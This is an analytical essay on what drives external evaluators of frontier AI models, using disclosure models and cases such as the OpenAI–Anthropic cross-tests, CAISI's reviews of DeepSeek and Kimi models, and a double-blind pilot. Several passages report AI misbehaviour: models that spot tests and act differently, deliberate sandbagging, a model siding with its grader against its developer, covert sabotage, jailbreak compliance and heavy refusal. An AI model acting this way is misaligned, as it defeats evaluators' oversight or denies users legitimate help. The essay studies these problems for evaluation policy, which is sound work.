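Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022), in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure*, show that watching the evaluator at work can leave a regulator worse off when the evaluator always wants the regulator to think better of the model. In their setup, a sender (here, the evaluator) chooses what evidence to gather, with more detailed evidence costing more, and then decides whether to pay a further fee to have the result certified and disclosed. They compare open gathering, where the receiver (here, the regulator) sees which investigation took place, with secret gathering, where the receiver sees only what the sender discloses.

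When the receiver can see whether the sender gathers evidence, the sender gathers none and discloses nothing. Evidence can raise the receiver's opinion in some cases only by lowering it in others, so on average the sender would bear the cost of gathering it for no gain. A receiver who can see that no investigation took place also has no reason to find silence suspicious. When gathering is secret, the receiver can't tell whether a silent sender is withholding bad news. If the receiver assumed that the sender knew nothing, the sender could investigate, publish good news and withhold bad news. When the cost of evidence is low enough, the sender does investigate, and the receiver learns something. In this model, the receiver never does better with open gathering and sometimes does worse.

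The fee matters too, and a higher one can make the report more informative. Suppose a model's safety is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and gathering evidence costs almost nothing. Whitmeyer and Zhang's conditions then imply that a developer-friendly evaluator finds out only whether safety is above or below twice the fee. With a fee of 0.1, its report removes 48% of the regulator's expected loss. With a fee of 0.25, it removes 75%. With no fee, it removes nothing, because the evaluator would have to publish all but the very worst results, and its only reason to gather evidence was the chance to hide bad news.

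These evaluators also learn very little, even when learning is nearly free. They buy only a pass-or-fail result, since further detail costs them something and benefits only the regulator. This result depends on detail costing more. Whitmeyer and Zhang contrast it with a 2019 model by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, in which every test costs the same but senders differ in what testing costs them. In that model, nearly everyone takes the test as costs fall towards zero. Frontier audits look more like Whitmeyer and Zhang's model, since a detailed account of what an AI model can do surely costs more than a pass-or-fail result.

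The result is slightly better with soft evidence. Whitmeyer and Zhang cite a 2015 paper by Harry Di Pei, which finds that advisers who secretly pay for information always pass on what they learn, because they don't buy detail they would then have to blur.

A developer-friendly evaluator that expects a regulator to ask which tests it completed may decide not to run them, which complicates the advice to ask. The regulator can avoid this problem by requiring a minimum set of tests, so that the evaluator can't openly skip testing.

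### When only the evaluator knows the cost

In Che and Kartik's model, everyone knows the cost of effort, but a regulator reading a frontier audit may not know whether a real search would take a week or a year. Economists do not yet seem to have applied a model with unknown effort costs to frontier audits, but the running example can show how one would work.

As before, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and a real search finds hard evidence in 80% of the dangerous ones. All the numbers are illustrative. The cost of a real search is now equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The evaluator learns the cost before it starts, but the regulator never does. The evaluator gains B whenever its evidence stops a dangerous model that a clean report would have let through. B could be the credit for such a finding.

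A search has a 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 chance of producing that evidence, so it is worth 0.16B to the evaluator. The evaluator searches whenever the cost is lower than this. Since costs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the chance of a real search, s, is also 0.16B, up to a maximum of 1. Putting s into the formula for a clean report gives the chance of danger.

| Evaluator's gain (B) | Chance of a real search (s) | Chance of danger after a clean report | Does the stricter regulator permit release? |
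|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 15.7% | No |
| 4 | 0.64 | 10.9% | No |
| 5 | 0.80 | 8.3% | Yes |
| 6.25 or more | 1 | 4.8% | Yes |

The stricter regulator accepts at most a 10% chance of danger and so needs s to be at least 0.69. That requires B to be at least about 4.3, or more than four times the cost of the most expensive search. B must be this large because most searches find nothing, either because the model is safe or the search misses the danger. With several evaluators, each might also leave the work to the others.

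Even a large B does not guarantee a search. The table assumes that a clean report leads to release, but the evaluator may expect the stricter regulator to refuse every model. In that case, finding danger would not change the decision, so the evaluator gains nothing by searching and doesn't search. Without a search, a clean report leaves the chance of danger at 20%, which is high enough that the regulator is right to refuse. Neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone.

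So when B is above 4.3, the same evaluator and regulator can settle into either of two stable patterns: the evaluator searches often enough to justify trust in its clean reports and the regulator trusts them, or it searches too little and the regulator distrusts them. A third equilibrium, between these two, is fragile. In it, with B = 6, the regulator would permit 72% of the models with clean reports, and the evaluator would search just often enough to leave the regulator indifferent between permitting and refusing them. An outsider who saw only the clean reports and the refusals might think the evaluator was lazy or the regulator stubborn, when each is responding to the other.

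The more lenient regulator, who accepts up to a 25% chance of danger, never has this problem. It releases models by default, so evidence of danger always changes its decision. With B = 2, the evaluator searches 32% of the time and finds about 51 of the 200 dangerous models. The same evaluator finds none when working for the stricter regulator, because that regulator's caution removes its reason to look. The lenient regulator still releases the other 149 dangerous models, so this isn't an argument for leniency, but a regulator who tightens its standard should check how that affects the evaluator's effort.

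### Proof of effort

The distrustful equilibrium persists because the regulator cannot tell a search that found nothing from no search at all. Suppose the evaluator can prove that it searched, for example with records it could only have produced by searching. The chance of danger after a clean report with proof is then 4.8%, so the regulator should permit release even if it distrusts evaluators in general. Because a proven clean report would lead to release, a finding of danger would now change the decision, which restores the evaluator's reason to search.

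With proof, B also doesn't need to reach 4.3. When B = 2, the evaluator still searches only 320 of the 1,000 models, but the regulator can release the models with a proven clean report and refuse the rest. It releases about 269 models, of which about 13 are dangerous. By the stricter regulator's count, total harm falls from 800 to about 659.

The regulator could get the same benefit from knowing the cost. If it knew that a particular search would have cost 0.1 and that the evaluator had 0.32 to gain, it could work out that the evaluator had reason to search, provided both expected a clean report to count.

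An evaluator has to prove how good its search was, as well as that it searched. If it proves that it ran tests able to find only 30% of dangerous models, a clean report still leaves a 14.9% chance that the model is dangerous. The stricter regulator needs proof of a search that would find at least 56% of dangerous models.

The evaluator's goal also matters. This one wants credit for findings that change a decision, and one that wants only to keep dangerous models off the market would respond differently. If the regulator refuses every model that lacks a proven search, the second evaluator can keep all the dangerous models off the market by visibly not searching. If it searched all 1,000 models, the 40 dangerous ones it missed would be released. Openness lets it avoid searching, as it does for Whitmeyer and Zhang's sender, though the two want opposite things. To get a search, a regulator would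 have to order one or choose an evaluator who also minds when safe models stay off the market.

### When nobody knows the cost

Sometimes the evaluator doesn't know the cost either. It may not know how many attempts it would take to uncover a hidden ability, or whether its usual methods work on a new kind of model. It then has to decide using the average cost, which is 0.5 in the example. It always searches if 0.16B is above 0.5, that is, if B is above about 3.1, and otherwise never searches.

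The regulator can benefit when the evaluator doesn't know its search costs either. With B = 4, an evaluator who knows its costs skips the expensive searches, so its clean reports carry a 10.9% risk and the stricter regulator rejects them. An evaluator who doesn't know its costs always searches, which lowers the risk to 4.8%, and the regulator can accept its clean reports. With B = 3 the effect is reversed, because the informed evaluator still carries out the cheapest 48% of searches while the uninformed one carries out none.

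That comparison generously assumes that every search runs to its end. Suppose instead that a release date stops each search once it has cost 0.5, and that the evaluator can't tell an unfinished search from a finished one that found nothing. No more than half of its searches are then complete, so a clean report leaves at least a 13.0% chance of danger. The stricter regulator refuses, and the evaluator has no reason to begin. Even a tireless and perfectly honest evaluator would be unable to say how informative its own clean report was.

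### What the developer's terms do to the cost

Much of the effort needed to look for problems in a frontier audit depends on what the developer provides. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide what an evaluator receives into access to the model, information about it and time, and combine these into three levels.

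| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some view of the internals, and further training on the evaluator's own data | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full view of the internals, and control over how further training works | Comprehensive | Step changes, or release decisions that depend on the results |

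Deeper access makes a given search easier or more effective. An evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can estimate how often it would give a dangerous answer, while a black-box evaluator has to sample many answers and count the dangerous ones. Training the model further can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Information also saves work. For example, an evaluator who knows which dangerous subjects the training data covered knows where to look first.

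Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. They argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because there isn't time to design new methods, build the software that lets a model use tools, or repeat tests that failed. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluator may end up with a clean report on a version that nobody releases.

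A developer can therefore influence how much an evaluator searches without asking anyone to hide anything. If restrictions double every cost in the running example, the stricter regulator can trust a clean report only when B is at least 8.7. Whether a developer gains from such restrictions depends on the regulator's default decision. If the regulator refuses release by default, a developer who wants to release should want the search to be easy, because it needs a clean report that the regulator will believe. If the regulator allows release by default, the developer can release unless the evaluator finds something, so it has reason to keep the search difficult. Developers also have other reasons to restrict access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or details that help attackers, and that supervising a long evaluation takes staff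 time.

### How far money can replace access

An evaluator with poor access might try to compensate with more queries or computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested this in simulated audits. They scored the auditing network's lie detection from 0.5, which is no better than guessing, to 1, which is perfect separation of lies from honest replies. With 3,000 transcripts but no view inside the language model, the network scored 0.90 on average. With only 100 transcripts and a view of one internal layer, it scored 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and that view, it scored 0.98. Access to one layer therefore raised the score slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in data did. Making the auditing network 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035.

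When the task was to catch a developer who swaps one answer for another, an auditing network that could see only the model's yes-or-no outputs did no better than guessing, however much data and computing power it had.

Other results suggest that evaluators may often not know their own costs. Scores based only on the text of the replies ranged from 0.78 for one language model to 0.91 for another, so experience with one model is a poor guide to the next. An auditing network that scored 0.99 on the kind of lie it had trained on averaged only 0.67 on kinds it hadn't seen, and fell to about the level of guessing on one of them. An evaluator could run such a detector at full strength, find no lies and sincerely believe that it had searched well. Goyal and colleagues could measure the shortfall because they knew which replies were lies, but someone auditing a new frontier model doesn't know that.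 Because the study used only three tasks and such small auditing networks, its figures are better evidence that exchange rates vary than of what the rate would be in a real audit.

### Models that recognise tests

The cost is hardest to estimate when the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen et al., 2025) gives an example that begins with a company that thinks there is a 50% chance its coding assistant is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its makers didn't intend. A misaligned assistant would deliberately write insecure code 1% of the time. If the assistant passes 1,000 tests, the chance that it is misaligned falls below 1 in 20,000.

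That calculation assumes that the assistant behaves the same way in tests and in use. A misaligned model that always recognised a test would pass all 1,000, and the chance of misalignment would stay at 50%. If it recognised 99% of tests and behaved well in those, 1,000 clean tests would lower the chance only to about 47.5%, and matching the original confidence would take 100,000 tests. So the same clean record could be strong evidence or almost none, depending on a recognition rate that the evaluator may have no good way to measure. Kovařík and colleagues use game theory to analyse the contest between tester and model, but they take the number of tests as given, so they don't address what would motivate an evaluator to pay for more.

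An evaluator can sometimes get around the problem with better access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes experiments with models that deliberately underperform on tests. Clever prompting did not reliably reveal what they could do, but further training on a single correct demonstration of the task did. The same training sometimes improved models that were not underperforming on purpose, so an evaluator who used it as a detector would raise false alarms. The running example leaves out false alarms, which would add to the cost because someone has to investigate each one.

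Apollo Research has proposed that outside evaluators examine the training run as well as the finished model, because a bad tendency may appear partway through training and then become hidden. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a digest of work on AI oversight, describes an experiment in which Apollo tested intermediate versions of an OpenAI model. In one scenario involving a broken promise, an early version sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time. Apollo expects that evaluators could carry out such assessments during training without delaying a release, but the assessments would require far more of the developer's confidential data.

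### A test that neither side could see

Much of the difficulty of getting access comes from mutual distrust. An evaluator who tests a model through the developer's servers has to reveal its questions, and if the developer trained on them, they would be spoiled for later use. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares this to a student seeing the exam paper in advance. The developer could hand over the model's weights instead, but it would risk losing its most valuable property.

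In August 2026, Google DeepMind and several partners published an attempt to solve both problems. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unused questions from a safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions. OpenMined, which wrote the software that coordinated the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that neither evaluator could see the weights and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

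MINT Research summarises *Double Blind Evals*, a technical report by Andrew Trask of OpenMined and 29 co-authors. The tests ran inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that even its owner can't look into. The two sides agreed beforehand what code the enclave would run and who would receive the results. Each side's code also contained secrets, so they could black out parts of it, provided those parts used only approved operations and couldn't reach the network. The enclave started only after both sides approved, and the hardware produced a signed statement, or attestation, of what it was running. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers to its questions, and gave Google a confidential report.

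The technical report puts the computing overhead at under 5%, citing measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia. The main burden was the human work of drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code. Some of that work should shrink with repetition, as contracts and approved code become reusable. The computing may get harder with larger models, which would need encrypted clusters of chips, whereas Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, fitted on a single chip.

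Attestation is also the closest thing so far to the proof of effort in the running example. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose using similar hardware to let outsiders verify benchmark results even if the developer and evaluator distrust each other, and they have built a prototype. A regulator who received such a statement would know that the evaluator had run a particular set of tests on a particular model.

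The Gemini pilot fell short of that. Some of Google's code proved too hard to replace with open components, so AVERI agreed to a set-up it could not fully inspect. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation, so a sceptic still has to trust Google. The partners published their method but no safety score, so the public learned that such a test is possible but not how safe Gemini is.

Hardware can also verify only what happens on the machine. It can show that a benchmark ran to completion, but much of the search for danger consists of experts trying one idea after another, and hardware can't show whether they tried the good ones. It also can't show whether the model recognised the questions as a test.

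## Does wanting a rival to fail make an evaluator more informative?

The most obvious rivals who might evaluate a developer are a competing AI company and the government of a competing country. Evaluators can also compete with each other for contracts, access and standing. An evaluator in that position wants to look better than its peers and may not care how the developer does.

### A negative weight on the developer's success

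Let V be what permission to release a model is worth to the developer. If the regulator permits release, the evaluator's payoff is

fee and credit − λV − cost of searching,

and if the regulator refuses, the λV term disappears. The number λ measures rivalry. A competitor that would pick up a tenth of whatever the developer lost has λ = 0.1. Shares in the developer reverse the sign. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, puts Microsoft's stake in OpenAI at roughly 27%, so on its shareholding alone Microsoft would have λ = −0.27 if it evaluated OpenAI. (Microsoft also sells AI products of its own, which pulls the other way.) Friendship with the developer's staff, or hope of a job there, makes λ negative too.

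A rival is most useful when the evidence is hard and the regulator permits release by default. Suppose a refusal would cost the developer $1 billion and λ is only 0.01. Evidence that stops the release is worth $10 million to the rival. In the running example, a search has a 16% chance of producing such evidence, so the rival would spend up to $1.6 million on the search even without a fee. The rival would also publish every danger it found, so if it reports none and the regulator knows it searched hard, the regulator can lower its estimate of the chance of danger to 4.8%.

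Even here, the rival has less reason to look for a danger that its own models share, since finding it might lead the regulator to refuse those models as well.

With soft evidence, the rival is useless, because it warns whatever it finds.

If the regulator refuses by default, the rival already has the outcome it wants. More evidence of danger would not change the decision, while evidence of safety, such as a high score on a fixed set of attacks, might lead to a release. The rival therefore withholds reassuring evidence or avoids gathering it. The stricter regulator in the running example would then keep refusing every model, including the 800 safe ones. A friend of the developer would help this regulator more, at least where good scores are hard evidence, because the friend would want to publish them.

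### Reporting only the failures

So far the running example has had no false alarms. Real tests do have them, and a rival can exploit them without inventing anything.

Suppose dangerous models fail a test 80% of the time, as before, but safe models also fail it 5% of the time. If 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, 160 dangerous models and 40 safe ones fail, so a failed test raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 20% to 80%.

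Now suppose the rival runs 20 independent tests of this quality and reports a failure whenever it gets one, without saying how many tests it ran. Practically all 200 dangerous models fail at least once. But a safe model has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of failing at least once, so about 513 safe models do too. The chance of danger after such a report is 200/713, or about 28%. A regulator who thinks the rival ran one test will believe the danger is nearly three times as likely as it is.

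More testing can thus make the regulator worse off. The table shows this with illustrative numbers for the lenient regulator, which has a three-to-one weighting and a 25% limit.

| What the rival does | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back | Total harm, in units of one safe model held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 200 | 0 | 600 |
| One test, always reported | 40 | 40 | 160 |
| 20 tests, reporting only that one failed | 0 | 513 | 513 |
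| 20 tests, all reported | almost none | almost none | close to 0 |

The last row is so good because a dangerous model fails 16 of the 20 tests on average and a safe one fails one. If the regulator could see all the results, a single failure would be strong evidence that the model was safe. (Real tests are rarely independent, so real figures would be less extreme.)

The rival can also run too many tests. If the regulator believes the rival ran more than 27, it ignores a report of one failure, because the chance of danger is still below 25%. A rival that can easily run more tests and can't prove how many it ran may therefore lose its influence.

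The regulator can require the rival to register its tests in advance and report them all, and can also run one new test itself. If the model fails that test too, the chance that it is dangerous rises from 28% to 86%.

### A competitor who might profit from approval

A rival's unverifiable advice is more informative when the rival might itself benefit from approval. *Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who must approve or prohibit a new technology and can only ask the firms involved. One incumbent dominates the existing market, while the other firms are entrants that earn nothing unless the regulator approves. After approval, the firm with the best version takes the whole market, but only the firms know how good each version would be. They can recommend a policy or stay silent, but they have no hard evidence.

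The entrant with the best version wants approval even if the technology is worse for society than what exists now, so its advice is of little use. Because the incumbent has something to lose, it recommends approval only if the new technology beats the old one and the incumbent itself would win the new market. The regulator can believe that recommendation. But if the incumbent opposes approval, the technology may be bad, or it may be good but a rival would win the market.

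Competition makes this worse. Each firm is equally likely to have the best version, so an incumbent would win half the time against one entrant and a tenth of the time against nine. It recommends approval no more often than it would win. As the number of firms grows, the technology is likely to be better, but the regulator gets fewer believable recommendations. If the regulator cares mainly about avoiding harm, the chance of approval falls towards zero.

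Callander and Li use FM radio as a historical example. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told the US communications regulator that FM would interfere with AM radio and with television. The regulator could not test these claims and imposed restrictions that delayed FM for well over a decade.

Callander and Li assume that firms say what would serve them if the regulator believed them, and stay silent if no policy would benefit them. They acknowledge other equilibria, including one in which all the firms tell the truth. They also exclude technologies for which firms can supply hard evidence, so the result fits a competitor's opinion about a frontier model better than a competitor's working attack on it. If the result applies to such opinions, a regulator should give more weight to a competitor's endorsement than to its warning.

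### Rivalry between evaluators

An evaluator with no stake in the developer's success may still want to look competent, and this alone can distort soft evidence. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) studies an expert who cares only about seeming well informed. After the expert reports and the truth comes out, readers revise their opinion of the expert's ability.

In the paper's simplest case, the truth and the expert's evidence can each take only two values. In the running example, a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous and the evaluator's evidence is right 75% of the time. If the evidence points to danger, the chance of danger rises to 43%. The model is still more likely to be safe, so an evaluator who wants to be proved right says "safe", just as it would if the evidence pointed to safety. The report is therefore uninformative, even though either regulator in the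 running example would refuse release if it knew the chance of danger was 43%. The evaluator has reason to report honestly only if its evidence is right at least 80% of the time, which is the chance that the model is safe before anyone sees the evidence.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that full honesty is almost never an equilibrium when evidence comes in finer grades. In their main examples, experts shade their reports towards what people already expect, because readers tend to take an extreme report as a sign of poor information. Wanting to outshine other experts doesn't change how experts report in this model, provided that their errors are independent and the truth always becomes known.

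Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2023) find in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage* that wanting a rival to fail affects how informative an expert is if one expert starts with a better reputation and the truth may stay hidden. Their experts are either infallible or fairly good, and each wants to raise its own reputation and lower the other's.

These numbers illustrate their argument. Readers think the stronger evaluator has an 80% chance of being infallible and the weaker one a 30% chance. An evaluator who isn't infallible is right 75% of the time. Danger and safety are equally likely, the truth never emerges, and readers take both reports at face value.

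| | Chance that the stronger is infallible | Chance that the weaker is infallible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reports | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
| After matching reports | 83% | 36% | 47 points |
| After opposite reports | 67% | 7% | 60 points |

A disagreement damages the stronger evaluator's reputation somewhat, but it nearly destroys the weaker one's. A stronger evaluator that cares about its lead therefore wants to disagree, and it contradicts its own evidence because it expects the weaker evaluator to have reached the same result. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez prove that full honesty cannot be an equilibrium when the experts' reputations are far enough apart and the truth is unlikely to emerge. In some cases the stronger expert always contradicts its evidence. More accurate evidence can strengthen the temptation, because it helps the stronger expert predict what the weaker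 one will report. The problem disappears when the two experts have equal reputations.

Frontier audits seem to offer the wrong conditions for rivalry to make evaluators more informative. A few evaluators have much better reputations than the rest, and a warning about a rare catastrophe may go unconfirmed for years. But no evidence cited here shows that AI evaluators behave as the model predicts, and the model is about soft evidence, which is easier for an evaluator to contradict than an attack that readers can rerun.

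### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August. Each tested through the other's API, the interface outside programmers use to access a model, and each relaxed some of the external safety filters on its own models so that the tests could run.

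*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models and two of its own. A version of Claude played the user in long simulated conversations, where it might, for example, ask for help with a crime. Another copy of Claude scored the replies. The scores combined about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. The scoring model didn't see which model it was judging, except in the rare cases when a model named itself.

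Anthropic judged that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were overall at least as well aligned as its own models. It was harsher on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which often helped simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user.

OpenAI (2025) also reported mixed results for its competitor Anthropic's Claude 4 models. They were the best of the models tested at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model past its safeguards. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, which limited both their errors and their usefulness.

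Each company's praise for the other's models is the most believable part, since it went against the company's commercial interest. The criticism needs more care, because both companies used tools they had built around their own models. Anthropic's software handled tool use in a format unfamiliar to OpenAI's models, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of transcripts. In a separate test of covert sabotage, Claude looked much more dangerous than OpenAI's models, but Bowman and colleagues attribute most of the difference to software that discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns. One of OpenAI's tests favoured Claude. OpenAI's staff had found the prompts by attacking their own models, so the company expected Claude to do well on them. Both companies warned against precise comparisons.

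Neither company behaved like the rival in the theory, who reports only dangers, but the exercise was a weak test of that theory. The models were already on sale, no regulator was waiting for the results, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before publication. Each company also knew that the other was about to publish a report on it, and they exchanged results beforehand. This arrangement guards against misunderstandings but also gives each company a reason to be lenient. Ehsan also worries that two dominant companies could certify each other and raise barriers to smaller competitors without making anyone much safer.

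Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety testing, because they take a lot of organising and require skill with unfamiliar models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported a second attempt in September 2026. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, relays the proposed terms, which were a legally binding agreement, API access to commercial models, and a promise not to keep data from the tests. Both Rai and Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as continuing. Two days later Ehsan, relying on a podcast's summary of the reporting, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan's account is thin evidence that the deal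 was abandoned, but none of these reports describes a signed agreement.

Ehsan suggests that a developer might refuse because a competitor with access could train a cheaper model on the developer's model's answers, a practice called distillation. The competitor would also learn where the developer's safeguards fail. And its written warning could become evidence in court if the developer released the model anyway. Elon Musk, whose own company competes with both, backs cross-testing but said that "the liability in that case would be enormous". That prospect gives a rival more reason to search for flaws and the developer more reason to keep the rival out. In November 2026, Kumari observed in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much safety testing still took place inside the companies that build the models.

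### The US government evaluates Chinese models

A developer that publishes its model's weights can't stop a rival from evaluating the model. Several Chinese developers publish their weights, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated their models since September 2025. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Department of Commerce.

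NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises CAISI's first report, which compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

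The government was open about its rivalry. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that American AI "dominates". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the "adversary" label. CAISI is also the American industry's main point of contact in government, so it has a motive to favour American companies as well as to find fault with Chinese ones.

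This rivalry can affect which tests an evaluator chooses. CAISI measured how often models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as American ones. The result is useful, but American models were unlikely to do worse on this test, and the key findings include no matching test for the American government's narratives.

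It's also unclear which answer a rival government wants. A finding that Chinese models are weak supports Lutnick's boast and discourages people from using them, while a finding that they are strong would support tighter export controls. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that various evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up. She attributes this to anxiety about losing a race, which leads people to seize on selective evidence. A careful evaluation may have little effect on readers who want a rival to look threatening.

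CAISI's later work is better protected against selective testing. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to check that it was running the model properly. It estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, but the model looked only about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. The choice of benchmarks can therefore favor a developer as well as a rival.

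DeepSeek's supporters could reply that some of CAISI's evidence is hard to check. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of converting software from one programming language to another, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. The gap may be larger on PortBench because of CAISI's choices, or because developers have trained on GPQA-Diamond's questions. Keeping a test private prevents such training but also stops outsiders from rerunning it.

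CAISI has also published results that favour the Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (December 2025), that model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored higher on one mathematics competition than every American model tested, though CAISI's summary emphasises that it lagged overall.

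Outside estimates give some support to the eight-month figure. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Epoch AI, a research group, estimates a gap of six to seven months between two more recent models, and that Mozilla estimates three to six months for open-weight models generally. These estimates concern different models and dates, but they suggest that rivalry has not grossly distorted CAISI's measurements. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. That can be consistent with a lag of several months, because the size of the gap depends on the test. In CAISI's own table, V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by three percentage points on one mathematics competition and by 39 on cyber tasks, so each side can choose an accurate number that suits it.

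In July 2026 CAISI tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, together with the UK's AI Security Institute. Involving a second government makes it harder for one evaluator to select results unnoticed, although Britain, as an American ally, is hardly neutral. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The evaluators had to limit their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

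## Does commitment to a mission make an evaluator more informative?

An evaluator that wants to prevent a catastrophe has a stake in the regulator's decision, just as a rival does, but the effect of that stake on the audit is harder to determine. People use the word "mission" for at least three motives. An accuracy-minded evaluator wants the regulator to decide correctly by the regulator's own standards. A cautious evaluator considers a missed danger worse than the regulator does. A pessimistic evaluator weighs the possible errors as the regulator does, but starts out believing that danger is more likely than the regulator thinks, before any testing.

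### Accuracy, caution and pessimism

An accuracy-minded evaluator has no reason to hide a finding, whether alarming or reassuring, because hiding it could only make the decision worse. It also doesn't need a fee to start searching. In the running example, a full search of 1,000 models cuts the stricter regulator's harm from 800 to 360, where one unit is the harm of holding back one safe model. An evaluator that cared about the decision as much as the regulator does would accept any search cost below that reduction of 0.44 per model. It wouldn't search at a higher cost, and it would be content to let someone else search instead.

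A cautious evaluator's effort depends on the regulator's default decision. A full search finds danger in 16% of models. If the regulator releases models by default, each of those findings prevents a dangerous release. If the regulator refuses release by default but would accept a clean report from a search it could verify, searching allows the release of the 80% of models that are safe, but also the 4% that are dangerous and escape detection. The table shows the value of a search to the evaluator, again with illustrative numbers.

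| How many times worse the evaluator thinks it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one | Value of a search if the regulator releases by default | Value of a search if the regulator refuses by default |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| 9 | 1.44 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 3.20 | 0 |
| 30 | 4.80 | −0.40 |

A very cautious evaluator therefore searches very well for a lenient regulator but reluctantly for a strict one. Above a ratio of 20, it prefers not to search at all, because even a clean report from a thorough search would lead to the release of more danger than the evaluator can accept.

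An evaluator that is more cautious than the regulator reports every danger it finds, but it may withhold some good news. An evaluator with a ratio of nine accepts at most a 10% chance of danger, while the lenient regulator accepts 25%. Suppose an early warning has raised the estimate to 40% and new tests lower it to 15%. The regulator would release the model if it saw the new results, but the evaluator wouldn't, so the evaluator is tempted to withhold them. If the tests had lowered the estimate to 5%, both would favor release and the evaluator would have no reason to withhold the results.

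A pessimistic evaluator might put the chance of danger at 50% when the regulator puts it at 20%. It expects a search to find danger 40% of the time instead of 16%, so if the regulator releases by default, it will spend up to 2.5 times as much on the search as an evaluator who shares the regulator's estimate. (Che and Kartik's motive to persuade is the equivalent for decisions that can take any value.) The pessimist publishes the dangers it finds, but reassuring results are again a problem. After a full search finds nothing, the stricter regulator puts the chance of danger at 4.8% and would release the model, but the pessimist still puts it at 16.7%. It might withhold proof of its search until a second, independent search had also found nothing, which would lower its own estimate to 3.8%.

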